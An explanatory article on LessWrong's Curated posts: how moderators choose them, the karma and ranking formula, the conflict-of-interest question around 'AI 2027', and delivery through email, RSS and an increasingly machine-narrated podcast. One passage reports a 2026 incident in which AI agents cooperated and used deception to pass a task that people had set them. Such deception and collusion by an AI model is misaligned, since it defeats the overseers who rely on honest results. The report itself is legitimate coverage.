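# LessWrong's Curated posts and the emails that carry them

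## How LessWrong sorts its posts

LessWrong is a discussion site about human reasoning and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Its moderators choose posts they consider especially worth reading and label them Curated. They put a star beside each Curated post's title, give it its own place on the homepage and email it to a mailing list. They choose about three a week, according to the site's FAQ, which team member Ruby Bloom wrote in June 2019 but which includes some figures from as late as January 2025.

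### The site and who runs it

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the habits of mind that lead people to false beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others began writing there in 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a community blog and filled it with a long series of essays on reasoning, which readers call the Sequences. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, activity peaked between 2011 and 2013 and then declined. This was partly because the main writers left. According to the wiki of the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction around 2013, and Scott Alexander, another regular contributor, moved most of his writing to his own blog. By 2015 there was little activity, and some users declared the site dead.

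LessWrong's present way of sorting posts dates from the site's relaunch as LessWrong 2.0. A team under Oliver Habryka took over the site in 2017 and relaunched it on new code. Volunteers had maintained it in their spare time until then, and *A Brief History of LessWrong* notes that the relaunch gave it its first full-time developers. The team renamed itself Lightcone Infrastructure in October 2021.

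Lightcone is a US nonprofit, and LessWrong brings in almost no revenue. In Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 fundraising post, Habryka reported that LessWrong and the group's other projects, excluding the campus, had cost about $1.7 million that year. He asked for roughly $2 million to get through 2026 and expected to shut Lightcone down if it raised less than $1.4 million. Donations on the fundraiser's page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, had reached $1,457,155 by June 2026. Bloom sees an advantage in relying on donations, because it gives the team less reason to chase clicks. Yudkowsky set LessWrong up as the property of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group that he co-founded, and the FAQ still lists MIRI as the legal party to the site's terms of use.

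That connection also explains much of the AI writing. Before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky ran a mailing list where he grew frustrated with how badly people reasoned. He turned to working on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and came back to teaching. According to the site's history, he hoped to build a culture that would keep producing people able to do AI safety research. So the essays on reasoning were partly a recruiting effort, and many of the readers they attracted cared about both subjects. Bloom adds another reason, which is that AI is the study of how minds work, so even someone interested only in human thinking can learn from its precision.

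LessWrong also automatically receives a lot of technical AI writing from the AI Alignment Forum, a second site run by the LessWrong team, where safety researchers discuss their work. Alignment is roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The two sites share user accounts, and every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, with an omega symbol beside its title. These posts have a separate score on each site, and a vote from someone with Alignment Forum voting rights changes both.

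### Karma

Those scores, called karma, are the running totals of readers' votes up or down on each post or comment. Bloom asks readers to use an upvote to mean "I want to see more of this" and to vote on the piece itself, whatever they think of its author. Users also have karma, which is the total earned by all their posts and comments.

Votes from users with more karma count for more, though an ordinary vote has been worth at most 2 points since February 2020, according to a reader's correction under LessWrong's FAQ. If ten people upvote a post, four with 2-point votes and six with 1-point votes, the post gains 14 points. Users who feel strongly can hold the button down to cast a strong vote. Bloom explains that votes are weighted because people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. The drawback, presumably, is that karma reflects the taste of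 established users more than that of the whole readership.

### Personal, Frontpage, Curated

Moderators review every new post, remove spam, and classify each post they accept as either a Personal blogpost or a Frontpage post. "Frontpage" is the name of a status, and the page that visitors land on is called the homepage. A Personal blogpost can be about nearly anything, including politics or the LessWrong community itself. A post's status, not its karma, determines whether the homepage's main list includes it by default. Frontpage posts appear there automatically, while Personal blogposts appear only if the reader asks for them. Curated status is added on top of Frontpage status, so a Personal blogpost must become a Frontpage post before it can be Curated.

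A Frontpage post must be broadly relevant to the site's main interests and timeless, meaning not about recent events. It must also try to explain, not persuade.

The thinking behind the first two requirements goes back to LessWrong's *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines*, which the team published during the open beta of 2017. The team wanted the Frontpage to be both a training ground for reasoning and an archive that people could build on. A discussion of what a politician did last week adds little to an archive. Hot-button politics also spread fast and crowded out other subjects, and the emotions involved made it hard for anyone to practise changing their mind. The guidelines also discouraged talk about the community itself, and subjects that the public was already discussing so heavily that a writer would struggle to add anything new.

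The rule about persuasion is the odd one, since most essays try to convince somebody of something. A member of the team explained in a site announcement, *1/9/2018 Update* (2018), that people given a platform will start using it to persuade, which gives them an incentive to exaggerate and to present only one side of the evidence. Because different people want to push readers in different directions, the result tends to be factional conflict. The writer conceded that the line is fuzzy and that much persuasion is fine, since reasoning would be useless if nobody could argue about what to do. Calls to donate or to stop doing something harmful have their place, but the team wanted them kept separate, on the Personal blog. This seems a sensible division, though a fuzzy line leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever sorts the post.

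Suppose a nurse notices that her ward rounds always run longer than she expects. She times sixty of them, compares the results with her guesses, and publishes what she found on LessWrong. The post is a Personal blogpost when she publishes it. It appears on her user page, and other people can find it if they have ticked the box for Personal blogposts, browse the full archive, or see it in the feed of recent discussion after someone comments.

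A moderator then reads the nurse's post. Moderators move a post to the Frontpage only if its author allows it, and she has left that setting on. Her subject, misjudging how long things take, is a question about reasoning. Her figures will be as interesting in five years as they are today, and she reports what she measured without pressing readers to act on it. The moderator makes it a Frontpage post. If the nurse had built the piece around last week's hospital strike, or ended by asking readers to sign a petition on staffing, it would probably have stayed where it was, still open to anyone who looked for it.

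Promotion to Frontpage can also take away an author's ability to moderate comments on her post. Authors need 50 karma to moderate comments on their own Personal blogposts but 2,000 on their Frontpage posts, so an author with 300 karma can delete a rude reply before the promotion but not after it.

The post is now visible to everyone who visits the homepage, and votes come in. Most Frontpage posts go no further, but if a moderator finds this one especially instructive, it can become Curated, which comes with a star and an email. Habryka described the same route in a comment under the site's introductory page, *About* (2017), by Pace, habryka and colleagues. A post goes from the personal blog to the Frontpage, where more users see it, and then perhaps to Curated, where a lot more do.

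In the first months after the site relaunched, anyone could post directly to the Frontpage, and moderators moved posts off it only if they broke the norms. The team already expected to set stricter requirements as the site grew, because the Frontpage would otherwise fill with posts of very uneven quality.

### How Latest Posts ranks by karma and age

Latest Posts is the main list on the homepage, and its order comes from a formula. Bloom describes the formula as the one that Hacker News uses, a technology forum where readers vote on links. The LessWrong team wrote it out in 2024, in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*:

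score = karma / (age + b)^a

Here *a* and *b* are constants. A post with twice the karma of another of the same age has twice the score. The denominator grows as a post ages, so a post that has stopped collecting votes sinks beneath newer ones. The constant *a* sets how steeply the score falls with age, and *b* keeps the score of a brand-new post from approaching infinity.

Neither Bloom nor the 2024 post gives LessWrong's values for the two constants. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) puts Hacker News's values at 1.8 for *a* and 2 for *b*, with age in hours, though these may have changed since. With those numbers, a story that gets no new votes keeps only about a hundredth of its opening score after a day. Scores on LessWrong may fall at a quite different rate. Hacker News also raised the vote count to the power of 0.8, which shrinks the advantage of very popular stories, and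 penalized some stories, such as controversial ones with more than 40 comments. LessWrong's written formula has neither feature, so "the same formula" describes its general shape but not every detail.

LessWrong users can raise or lower the weight of whole topics, and the default settings boost posts tagged Rationality or World Modeling (writing about how the world works). The team added these boosts when AI posts seemed likely to crowd out everything else.

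The formula's main advantage is that readers can understand it and know roughly what their votes will do. But the team came to think that its drawbacks outweighed its simplicity, because it "basically only shows you things that were posted recently", and the best post for a newcomer is unlikely to be from the past fortnight. In 2024 the team therefore changed the default list for logged-in users to a mixture, half from Latest Posts and half from a recommendation engine that draws on the archive. In 2025 it added a homepage feed that mixes old and new posts, but Habryka was not satisfied with the feed and thought it showed him too many old posts.

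### Why moderators pick some posts by hand

A list that turns over this quickly suits people who visit every day. In January 2018, a user asked under *1/9/2018 Update* how the Curated section came about. The reply explained that moderators discuss what people have written and promote some of it to a section that updates slowly. The slower pace makes the section easier for more people to follow, and the promoted posts get more visibility.

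LessWrong users published 748 posts in November 2025, according to Habryka's count in the Lightcone Infrastructure fundraiser, though a writing residency had raised that month's total. At three a week, moderators would have curated about 13 of them, or fewer than one in fifty. A person with a job can read 13 posts in a month, but hardly anyone can read all 748.

Moderators choose the Curated posts, though the site could instead take the three with the highest karma each week. The team gave a reason for relying on moderators in the 2017 LessWrong guidelines, in a discussion of moderation in general. When thousands of people vote, no single voter has much reason to think hard about a vote, and few have time to notice how the votes together are changing the site. The team compared karma to what psychologists call System 1, the mind's fast and automatic judgments, and moderators to System 2,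 its slow and deliberate ones.

Some later experience supports the worry about votes. When the team first tested its recommendation engine, readers in the test group clicked on posts 20 to 30 percent more often than the control group did, but the engine did this by serving the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. One of the developers reports in *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* that votes didn't help correct this, because people voted rarely and voted on the clickbait at least as much as on other posts. The developers eventually made the engine draw half of its picks from posts more than a year old, accepted fewer clicks, and read through the recommendations to check their quality. The test covered recommendations, not Curated posts, and didn't measure whether moderators have good taste. But it suggests that picking the week's three highest-scoring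 posts would be a poor substitute for having someone read the posts and choose.

Choosing by hand relies heavily on a few people's opinions, which readers can't check the way they can check a formula. As a partial remedy, included in the January 2018 answer, moderators explain each choice in a brief public comment beneath the post, called a Curation notice.

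## How moderators choose a post

According to LessWrong's FAQ, the moderators curate posts that seem to them "especially well-written, insightful, instructive, or otherwise important". A post needs only one of these qualities, and "otherwise important" could cover nearly anything. The FAQ's entry on Curated posts sets no minimum karma and doesn't rank the qualities, so a moderator can choose a plain but useful post over a beautifully written one.

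Every candidate must already be a Frontpage post. Bloom adds in the FAQ that in practice this rules out almost all organizational announcements, along with news that won't matter in a few years. Bloom's wording is "basically never", and moderators have made exceptions.

The notices give a better idea of what moderators like. Bloom once curated an essay on writing by Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific blogger. Bloom called writing one of the foundations of civilization, but he also chose the essay because it had helped him personally. He had worried that he was writing the wrong way because he didn't churn out quick, bad drafts, and the essay made him feel free to work in his own way. He curated a post on drone warfare because it combined familiar pieces and showed that the result was already possible. He thinks people today are bad at imagining new technology, and he wanted to counter that.

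### Who decides

Bloom and Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, are among the moderators who sign Curation notices. In August 2026, LessWrong's team page listed both in a core team of four, with Habryka and Robert Mushkatblat, who is responsible for technical leadership. It listed Ben Pace, Rafe Kennedy and a user called jacobjacob as other Lightcone staff, and Matthew Graves and a user called Elizabeth under a separate heading for moderators.

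Parts of the page are out of date. It still describes the team as legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, though Lightcone is now a separate registered nonprofit. So the list is a fair guide to who might pick a post, but probably not an exact one.

Bloom, writing under his username Ruby, said in 2023 that the team tries to give every decision a single owner, who makes the decision and answers for the result, though others can weigh in. At that time Bloom led the team and made the final call on anything he hadn't delegated. Habryka had stepped back from daily moderation and would overrule him only in exceptional circumstances. Their roles may have changed since then. The team page lists Habryka as the project lead, and he wrote in late 2025 that he had spent a lot of the year thinking and writing about moderation.

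One moderator can almost certainly curate a post alone, although *1/9/2018 Update* described moderators in January 2018 as discussing posts before promoting any. Moderators write their notices in the first person singular, and Bloom has referred to "my curation choice today". He once curated a post five minutes after a different one had gone up, which would have been unlikely if the moderators had agreed on the week's choices beforehand. The team revoked his pick, though he still thought the post deserved curation and should follow shortly.

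The arrangement has one clear advantage: each choice has somebody's name on it. It also makes the Curated list partly a record of what a few people happened to find interesting that week.

### Suggestions and the dashboard

Moderators can draw on other people's suggestions when looking for candidates. In May 2018 the team built them a dashboard, the Sunshine Sidebar, which showed all new posts, new comments from users with 10 karma or less, comments readers had reported, and Frontpage posts somebody had suggested for curation. The developer hoped it would help moderators catch spam and quarrels early and curate on a more reliable schedule.

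The team wanted experienced users to make suggestions too. Anyone with at least 2,000 karma would get a "suggest curation" button on Frontpage posts. Clicking it would add the post to a list on the dashboard, next to the usernames of everyone who had suggested it. Moderators would still make the final choice, with the "vague goal" of picking a post with several endorsements every couple of days.

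The button didn't work for one user, who clicked it and got only an error message in the browser's console. The developer had tested it only on moderator accounts, which have wider permissions. Letting ordinary users change one thing about a post without giving them full access to it turned out to be fiddly. The developer restricted the button to moderators and hoped to have a broader version working in a week or so, but was inclined to finish an overhaul of the karma system first.

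It is unclear whether ordinary users ever got the button. The FAQ's entry on Curated posts doesn't mention it. In about 2023, someone suggested bringing money or spendable karma into curation. Another user objected that people would game the system, and said that moderators were already good at picking posts and that anyone who thought they had missed one could message them. This advice suggests that ordinary users had no button, though this person may not have known about one.

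The EA Forum did get a version of the original idea working. Lizka, who ran curation there, said that some people could suggest a post from a menu under its title, but she alone made the final decisions.

After choosing a post, a LessWrong moderator finishes by writing a Curation notice. Some notices are very short. Raemon introduced one post with two sentences of praise, then asked, without answering, how anyone should evaluate advice on strategy when the people who have shown they understand strategy often have agendas of their own. Other notices run to several paragraphs, and in these the moderator's reasoning is easiest to follow.

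### A news report that passed the five-year test

In 2026 Bloom curated a report on the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents cooperated and resorted to deception to pass a task that people had set them. He chose it because the whole thing was "bonkers" and he thought people would still care about it in five years. He wrote that the team prefers posts with that kind of lasting interest, and acknowledged that the report at first looked like the passing news the team avoids.

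This test is easier to use than the FAQ's "a few years", and it depends on how long a post will matter, regardless of what kind of post it is. A plane crash investigation is news when it comes out, but engineers may still consult it decades later. The test is still hard to apply, because a moderator has to guess during the excitement what will look important afterwards.

Bloom seems to have known about the risk. In another notice, written during what he called a very busy news week or month, he said he had skipped many good posts related to the news. He chose one about the hard questions that remain when people treat reasoning as a simple matter of updating probabilities, largely because he wanted a break from current events. He also admitted that he hadn't thought long enough to know whether he agreed with all of it, so a moderator can evidently curate a post without vouching for its conclusions.

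He was similarly measured about the Hugging Face report. He thought it was limited and left many questions open, and he hoped investigations of any later incidents would be more thorough. But he thought it was much better than having only a first-party account, and he got more from it than from the summaries or Twitter. He was also struck that the investigators had spent an estimated $400,000 on AI services to analyze roughly a week of activity, which made him wonder what would happen if the AI systems doing the analysis were themselves untrustworthy.

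Bloom also presented the preference for timeless posts as the team's and the prediction about five years as his own. In 2023 he had suggested that moderators always separate their own judgments from policies the team plans to endorse. The distinction helps readers who think the report was a poor choice see that they disagree with his forecast, not with the site's rules.

### "AI 2027" and Lightcone's interest in it

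A post that the moderators' own employer helped make is a harder case for the system. "AI 2027", published by the AI Futures team in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, with two alternative endings. When Raemon curated it, he disclosed that Lightcone had done a lot of work on the scenario's website, though he had been only briefly involved. He also said he had taken part in one of the war games that informed the scenario.

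The disclosure was honest but brief for an interest of this size. Habryka later estimated that Lightcone deserved around 30 percent of the credit for the project's impact, and he cited that impact as a reason to donate to Lightcone. So the organization that employs the moderators stood to gain if more people read "AI 2027". Disclosure allows readers to discount the recommendation, but someone with a stake still made the decision.

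The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives Lightcone grants, is much stricter about conflicts of interest. A panel recommends where the fund's money should go. According to Habryka, roughly half of the panel's members have historically had to stay out of recommendations about Lightcone, whose staff are friends with many of the people the fund recruits. LessWrong would struggle to copy this, because most of the people on its team page work for Lightcone. But it could still have asked one of the two moderators listed separately to make the choice and write the notice.

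In his notice, Raemon praised the amount of research behind the scenario and said it was concrete enough to picture and to disagree with. He also linked to two earlier posts that argued against its central assumption, which is that current trends in AI will continue more or less as they are. He was only a bit over 50 percent confident in that assumption himself.

He also criticized the piece for having only two scenarios, which came across to him as a rhetorical device for telling readers to change their actions or end up in the bad one. He believed the writers hadn't intended this, but he would have liked a third scenario about a different kind of worry, which might have got people to think through how events could unfold instead of picking a side to argue for.

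This comes close to a complaint that the post tried to persuade readers, when Frontpage posts are supposed to explain. Raemon curated it anyway. He apparently treated the fault as one consideration among several, and he mentioned it in the notice, where readers could see it.

### Must a Curated post be well supported?

Moderators can choose a post despite faults they admit, but some readers thought Raemon should not have chosen "How to Use Bureaucracies", an essay Samo Burja posted in July 2018, because its faults were too serious.

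Burja took the essay from a book draft. He describes a bureaucracy as an automated system of people that a competent person sets up to save time when nobody is both able and trustworthy enough to take over the whole job. In his account, it stays useful while it has an "owner", usually its creator, who understands it well enough to change its procedures as the world changes. An official head without that understanding may be just another bureaucrat.

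Raemon curated the essay almost a year after it appeared. It was never very popular. On LessWrong's *Bureaucracy* page it has 64 points, including any votes that curation brought in, while a later post on the same subject has 137. Raemon explained that moderators generally try to curate recent posts, but also want the Curated list to contain things that stand the test of time. He thought this essay did, because it roughly matched all of his own experience with bureaucracies, he had recently linked to it to make a point, and it played an important part in how he thought about coordinating groups. He still had doubts about the evidence, noting that it's fairly easy to theorize about society from an armchair, and he encouraged Burja to rewrite the piece with examples.

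One commenter who knew the academic literature on the subject objected that the essay ignored most of it. The commenter argued that individuals neither design nor control most bureaucracies, and that once an organization grows beyond about a dozen people, its structure and incentives matter more than what its owner wants. The commenter cited the US Department of Homeland Security, which began with a clear goal that almost immediately had little to do with how the department worked.

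Another user replied that nobody should have to read everything on a topic before posting some thoughts about it. The critic agreed but said that Burja hadn't offered the essay as tentative thoughts, and that it read like the conclusions of an extensive review.

Other readers supplied the real cases that the essay lacked. Robert Moses, the official behind many of New York City's bridges, highways and parks, seemed to fit the theory well, since he ran several public bodies that got things built. The reader who brought up the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency dating from 1933, thought it fitted less well, because economic development isn't a routine task that a competent person hands off to save time.

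A couple of people also told Raemon privately that they doubted the post should be curated. He answered publicly that "the standard for curated is not, and cannot be, peer review". He would personally like LessWrong to have something closer to peer review, but he thought requiring it for curation would defeat two of the main goals: providing a consistent set of posts worth reading, and giving authors a reward they can reasonably aspire to. Most of those authors are hobbyists, or professionals whose main work is something else. He added that this essay was no more of an armchair exercise than many other posts the team curates.

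Raemon is surely right about peer review. A site that recommends posts every week can't hold one for months while specialists review it, as a journal can, and few hobbyists would put up with that process without the prospect of an academic career.

It's a weaker defense of this particular choice. Moderators could apply a standard between peer review and none at all, such as asking the author for a few real examples or asking one person who knows the field to read the post. Burja's essay had already waited nearly a year, so the need to keep readers supplied doesn't explain why Raemon couldn't have asked for the rewrite first and curated the result. An amateur who sees a confident essay earn a star without much evidence may also decide that evidence is optional. If many other Curated posts are just as speculative, that is a reason to worry about them too.

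### The annual Review

LessWrong now has a slower and more critical check, its annual Review, in which users reassess how well posts from an earlier year have held up. The Review of posts from 2024 was still under way in early 2026. Users write reviews, some of which answer questions such as what the post adds to the conversation and how it affected the reviewer's thinking and actions. Users also vote, and reviewers mention giving a post +4, or say it would have earned +9 with better arguments. Raemon has called for more reviews, especially critical ones.

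The delay lets reviewers make some useful judgments that a moderator can't make when picking a post within weeks of its publication. One reviewer, who does laboratory work in the area, found an overview of human biological enhancement largely accurate for its time but called one of its claims premature, much as a journal referee might. Another had been very impressed by a post on escaping spells of laziness but reported never remembering to read it during one. An author reviewing his own work said it was badly written and had deserved the pushback it got.

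The Review also has weaknesses. Reviewers are volunteers, so a post may not get one who knows the subject. One user wanted to see a review of a post about enhancing intelligence but didn't feel able to write a good one, and instead named four people who might. Votes are also influenced by how a post was first received. Another user thought a post's advice was too obvious to vote for under normal circumstances, but voted for it anyway, partly because it already had 241 upvotes. Reviews of a Curated post also arrive a year or more after subscribers received the post by email.

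## How Curated posts reach readers

When a moderator curates a post, a star appears beside its title and the post moves to the top of the main homepage list. LessWrong also emails the post to subscribers and adds it to an RSS feed, which people follow through a separate app. A narrated version comes out on a podcast.

### The star and the top of the list

Posts normally move down the Latest Posts list as they age, however good they are, but LessWrong puts the few most recently curated posts at the top. This helps older posts most. Burja's essay on bureaucracies was nearly a year old when Raemon curated it, too old for any plausible number of new votes to bring it back up among that week's posts.

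The FAQ still describes an older layout, in which the three most recent picks had a separate Curated section on the homepage. One new user looked for this section and couldn't find it. A moderator explained that the homepage had changed since Bloom wrote the FAQ, and that Curated posts were now the first few in the Latest list, marked with stars to the left of their titles. If the list still shows three Curated posts at a time and moderators choose three a week, each post stays at the top for about a week.

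The homepage has become more crowded. *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*, which announced the new feed in 2025, said the site was "crammed with sections" for posts, short notes, popular comments and featured content, and that users were missing things they would have liked to see. Recommendations also fill half of the default list for logged-in users. A place at the top is probably still valuable, but it has more competition than in 2018.

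The star is more useful to someone looking back through the archive. The All Posts page has a filter that shows only Curated posts, so a reader can browse years of the moderators' choices. LessWrong also puts a list headed "Curated and popular this week" at the foot of some pages, but it mixes the moderators' picks with posts that are just getting a lot of attention.

### One post per email

LessWrong appears to email Curated posts one at a time, unlike the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose weekly Forum Digest collects several posts from the EA Forum. When a reader asked about a newsletter in *is there a lesswrong newsletter i can subscribe to*, Raemon replied that the Curated list sends an email about every three or four days, which is roughly what you would expect if each post gets its own email. In *LessWrong email subscriptions?*, Raemon asked readers what other emails they wanted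 and suggested, among other things, a new option to batch various kinds of email into a daily or weekly digest.

It is less clear whether the email contains the whole post. Even Bloom once asked another user whether an email had included a post's text or only a link. The difference could affect how people read. One user objected to Raemon's digest idea because people might believe a title's claim and disregard the caveats in the post. An email with only a title and a link would have the same problem, while the full text would at least include the caveats.

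The email matters enough that moderators have declined to curate a post because LessWrong couldn't send the email for it. Bloom had already written a Curation notice for a piece about people with extremely little altruism and empathy. But the piece was cross-posted from the EA Forum, and cross-posts broke the curation email for "boring technical reasons". The team didn't formally curate the piece, though Bloom left his notice up, so a comment that begins with "Curated" doesn't always mean that the post was curated.

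To subscribe, a reader clicks the subscribe button in the homepage's sidebar and chooses email or RSS. (The FAQ places this button beneath the old Curated section.) Readers can also use the button to subscribe to every post above a chosen karma score, in which case voters select the posts instead of moderators. To stop the Curated emails, a subscriber clicks their username, then Edit Account, and unsubscribes there. The setting may be hard to find, since Raemon called the list of email options "pretty horrible" and noted that it didn't fit on one screen.

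The emails don't always arrive. The reader who asked about a newsletter had already clicked the button and received nothing. Raemon suggested checking the spam and promotions folders, then looked at the account and found that its settings seemed right, but the reader still reported getting no emails.

### How often moderators curate

In 2018, the team's goal was a Curated post every couple of days, which would mean three or four a week. The FAQ's average is three a week, or about 156 a year. Raemon estimated an email every three or four days, which would mean about two Curated posts a week, or between 90 and 120 a year.

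These figures may all have been right when people wrote them, since the pace can change. It is hard to say which is closest for 2025 and 2026, because several moderators make picks and only a handful of examples are known. Raemon curated "AI 2027" after it came out in April 2025, and Bloom signed at least four Curation notices around the time of the Hugging Face incident in 2026. LessWrong doesn't appear to publish a running total, so an exact figure would require filtering the All Posts page and counting. Without that count, "two or three a week" is a reasonable summary.

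Moderators try to leave some time between picks, which is why the team revoked the one Bloom made five minutes after another. The gap matters much more if every pick triggers an email than if LessWrong collects its picks in a weekly digest, because subscribers would receive two essays at once and many would presumably read only one. The second post would also push an older one off the top of the homepage sooner.

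### How many people open the emails

The mailing list had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, according to LessWrong's FAQ, and typically more than half of them opened each email. Each Curated post therefore got roughly 15,000 opens or more, for a total of about 30,000 a week at two posts a week, or 45,000 at three.

The weekly totals count opens rather than people, and the published figures don't show whether the same subscribers open every email. If they do, the list reaches only about 15,000 people, who each see every post. If different subscribers open different emails, depending on the title, the list could reach most of the 30,000 over a week or two, though many of them would see only an occasional post.

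An open is also a poor measure of reading. The FAQ doesn't explain how LessWrong counts opens, but senders usually put a tiny invisible image in the email and record when the recipient's mail program fetches it. Some programs, including Apple's, can fetch images in advance to protect privacy, which registers an open even if nobody looked at the email. Other programs block images, so some people who read the email aren't counted. Someone who reads two sentences also counts the same as someone who finishes a long essay.

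Even if many of the recorded opens are false, this is a large audience for a hobbyist. If only one subscriber in ten read a post properly, that would still be 3,000 people. The nurse would struggle to get that many readers for her ward-round timings on her own blog.

The January 2025 figures are nearly two years old, and the list may have grown since. In Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 fundraiser, Habryka reported that almost twice as many people had visited LessWrong that year as in previous years, with around 65 percent more sessions and page views. The number of subscribers may not have grown as fast. Habryka noted that hundreds to thousands of people seemed to be coming to the site from AI language models every day, and someone who follows a chatbot's link to one page has little reason to join a mailing list.

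### RSS

RSS is a standard format in which a website lists its newest posts. A reader gives the list's address to an app, which checks it regularly and shows anything new. RSS suits people who don't want more email, and posts can't end up in a spam folder. The reader who never received the emails had also tried RSS and found it confusing to set up, but another user, who followed feeds through a customizable start page, called it "trivially easy". LessWrong hasn't published how many people follow Curated posts this way.

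### From a human narrator to a machine

Podcasts also use RSS, with audio files instead of text. LessWrong's podcast began in June 2022, when a member of the team asked Perrin Walker, who works under the name Solenoid Entity, to record Curated posts. Walker had edited the podcast version of Scott Alexander's blog for five years and narrated it since 2020. He recorded quickly, and the podcast launched with five episodes. At that point, it consisted of a person reading aloud the posts that moderators had chosen.

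In July 2023, TYPE III AUDIO's *Announcement* introduced an experiment in which the company's software would narrate all new LessWrong posts. The existing podcast would now carry Curated posts and any others with more than 125 karma, and a second podcast would carry every post with more than 30. Walker, who was working with the company, would keep narrating most Curated posts "for now".

Besides reading the text aloud, the software announced headings and lists, described images when the writer had supplied a description, and skipped long web addresses and academic citations. One listener heard it wrongly announce the end of a list that had never begun. The same person noticed that the audio didn't match a sentence the company had since edited, and raised the more serious possibility that someone could listen to an essay without knowing that its author had later added a note retracting all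 of it. TYPE III AUDIO replied that it could redo a recording on request and was working on detecting significant edits automatically.

Some listeners were delighted, including one with failing eyesight who listened to a lot of their reading material. Others missed Walker. One, whose only regular contact with LessWrong had been the podcast, found the machine's emphasis so unnatural that the essays became confusing. They skipped every machine-narrated episode, and after months with nothing else they had lost touch with the site. A member of the LessWrong team agreed that human and machine narration should have separate podcasts, but said that money was tighter and that paying a person to narrate every Curated post was less obviously worth it.

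TYPE III AUDIO said in 2023 that its software's voice cost about $1 per hour of audio, compared with $10 for a more natural synthetic voice that one listener had recommended. At the cheaper rate, generating a 94-minute episode costs about $1.60, though people may also spend time correcting it. A human narrator needs at least 94 minutes to read the same episode once.

In *Things Solenoid Narrates*, written the year after the experiment began, Walker still listed human narrations of all the Curated posts among his work, but he predicted that narration by non-celebrities would be essentially redundant within one or two years. He planned to keep recording the LessWrong podcast as long as listeners' donations justified the time.

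By February 2026, a synthetic voice narrated most of the episodes, and perhaps all of them. LessWrong's listing on Apple Podcasts, by then titled "LessWrong (Curated & Popular)", credited TYPE III AUDIO with the narration of all seven episodes it displayed. The outline of one included what looks like the name of a synthetic voice, "en-US-AvaMultilingualNeural". Walker may have recorded episodes outside this small sample.

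### Why an episode doesn't prove curation

The podcast still includes every post with at least 125 karma as well as every Curated post, so a listener can't tell from an episode alone whether a moderator curated the post. The episode's release date doesn't show this either. One February 2026 episode, about the best age to freeze eggs, came out ten days after the post. A moderator may have curated the post in the meantime, or the post may have taken that long to reach 125 karma.

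Most recent episodes probably aren't Curated posts. Those seven episodes came out in little more than a week, and Pod Engine's *LessWrong Curated Podcast*, an independent directory page, listed the podcast as daily in October 2026. If moderators choose three posts a week and the podcast publishes seven, at least four of the seven were included for their karma. The directory's use of the podcast's older name makes it even easier to assume that every episode is a Curated post. Readers can check whether a post is Curated by looking for the star on LessWrong.

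The podcast's episode count gives a rough upper limit on how often moderators curate posts. Pod Engine counted 1,030 episodes in the 224 weeks between 20 June 2022 and 5 October 2026, or about 4.6 a week. If the podcast has included every Curated post, moderators can't have averaged more than that. The actual rate could have been lower, such as two or three a week.

The podcast's audience is harder to estimate than the mailing list's. Pod Engine found 14 ratings on Apple Podcasts in the United States and 60 on Spotify, but very few podcast listeners leave ratings, and these may reflect opinions of either Walker's narration or the machine narration.

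## AI, rationality and influence on readers

Moderators can only curate what people write, and since 2022 a great deal of that has been about AI.

### The surge in AI posts

LessWrong's six broadest topic labels, called core tags, are Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Community and Practical. In *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), Raemon reported that none of them covered more than 30 percent of posts in 2021. In April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while most other topics held steady, and much of the time the main list was almost entirely about AI. His count excluded only posts with negative karma, and AI's share was even larger with a higher cutoff, so voters weren't filtering out the AI posts.

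Raemon attributed the surge to several things happening at once. Yudkowsky had published two bleak posts about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI, and two impressive AI systems, PaLM and DALL-E 2, came out at about the same time. Raemon thought these events persuaded many people that the danger was real, and that they wrote posts while working out what they thought about it. Programs that recruited people into alignment research were also starting to produce results.

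Raemon wasn't sure this was bad, since he considered AI the most urgent problem in the world, but he and Bloom were uneasy. LessWrong had always attracted fairly varied people with fairly varied interests, and someone with something else to contribute might see nothing but AI and leave. Raemon also thought that good work on AI depended on the site's culture of careful reasoning, because the subject is full of hard philosophical problems and of political questions that tend to make people think badly. He acknowledged that one prominent AI researcher disagreed about how much rationality matters to such work.

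Readers were split over the amount of AI content. One said there was too much to read, so they read almost none of it and visited less often. This reader also said that posts rarely cited earlier work, so they couldn't tell from a skim whether an idea was new or reinvented. Another, a non-technical person in a rural area, had severe anxiety about AI and had hidden the AI tag, but still saw posts that were untagged or mentioned AI only in passing. This person was close to blocking the whole site. A third, who had been there since the beginning, came "pretty much just for the AI related content" and only occasionally clicked on anything else.

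A topic filter helps anxious readers somewhat, but it doesn't help readers who can't tell which AI posts are worth their time. Curation helps them because someone reads the posts first and picks some.

### What the team changed

Some people asked why the team didn't move the AI posts to the Alignment Forum. Raemon answered that the Forum was meant for a small amount of especially good material that researchers could link to professionally, and that moving posts wouldn't change what LessWrong's users were thinking about.

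The team commissioned one set of new posts, a polished version of a handbook from the Center for Applied Rationality, which Raemon called an "emergency injection of rationality". But commissioning was expensive, so the team mostly promoted older writing. The Sequences run to about 400 posts, so it made a selection that a newcomer could read in a weekend. It also built a system that automatically rotated older series of posts on the homepage, and limited the random picks from the archive to Rationality and World Modeling.

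The default boost for those two topics in Latest Posts came next, and was in place by the end of January 2023.

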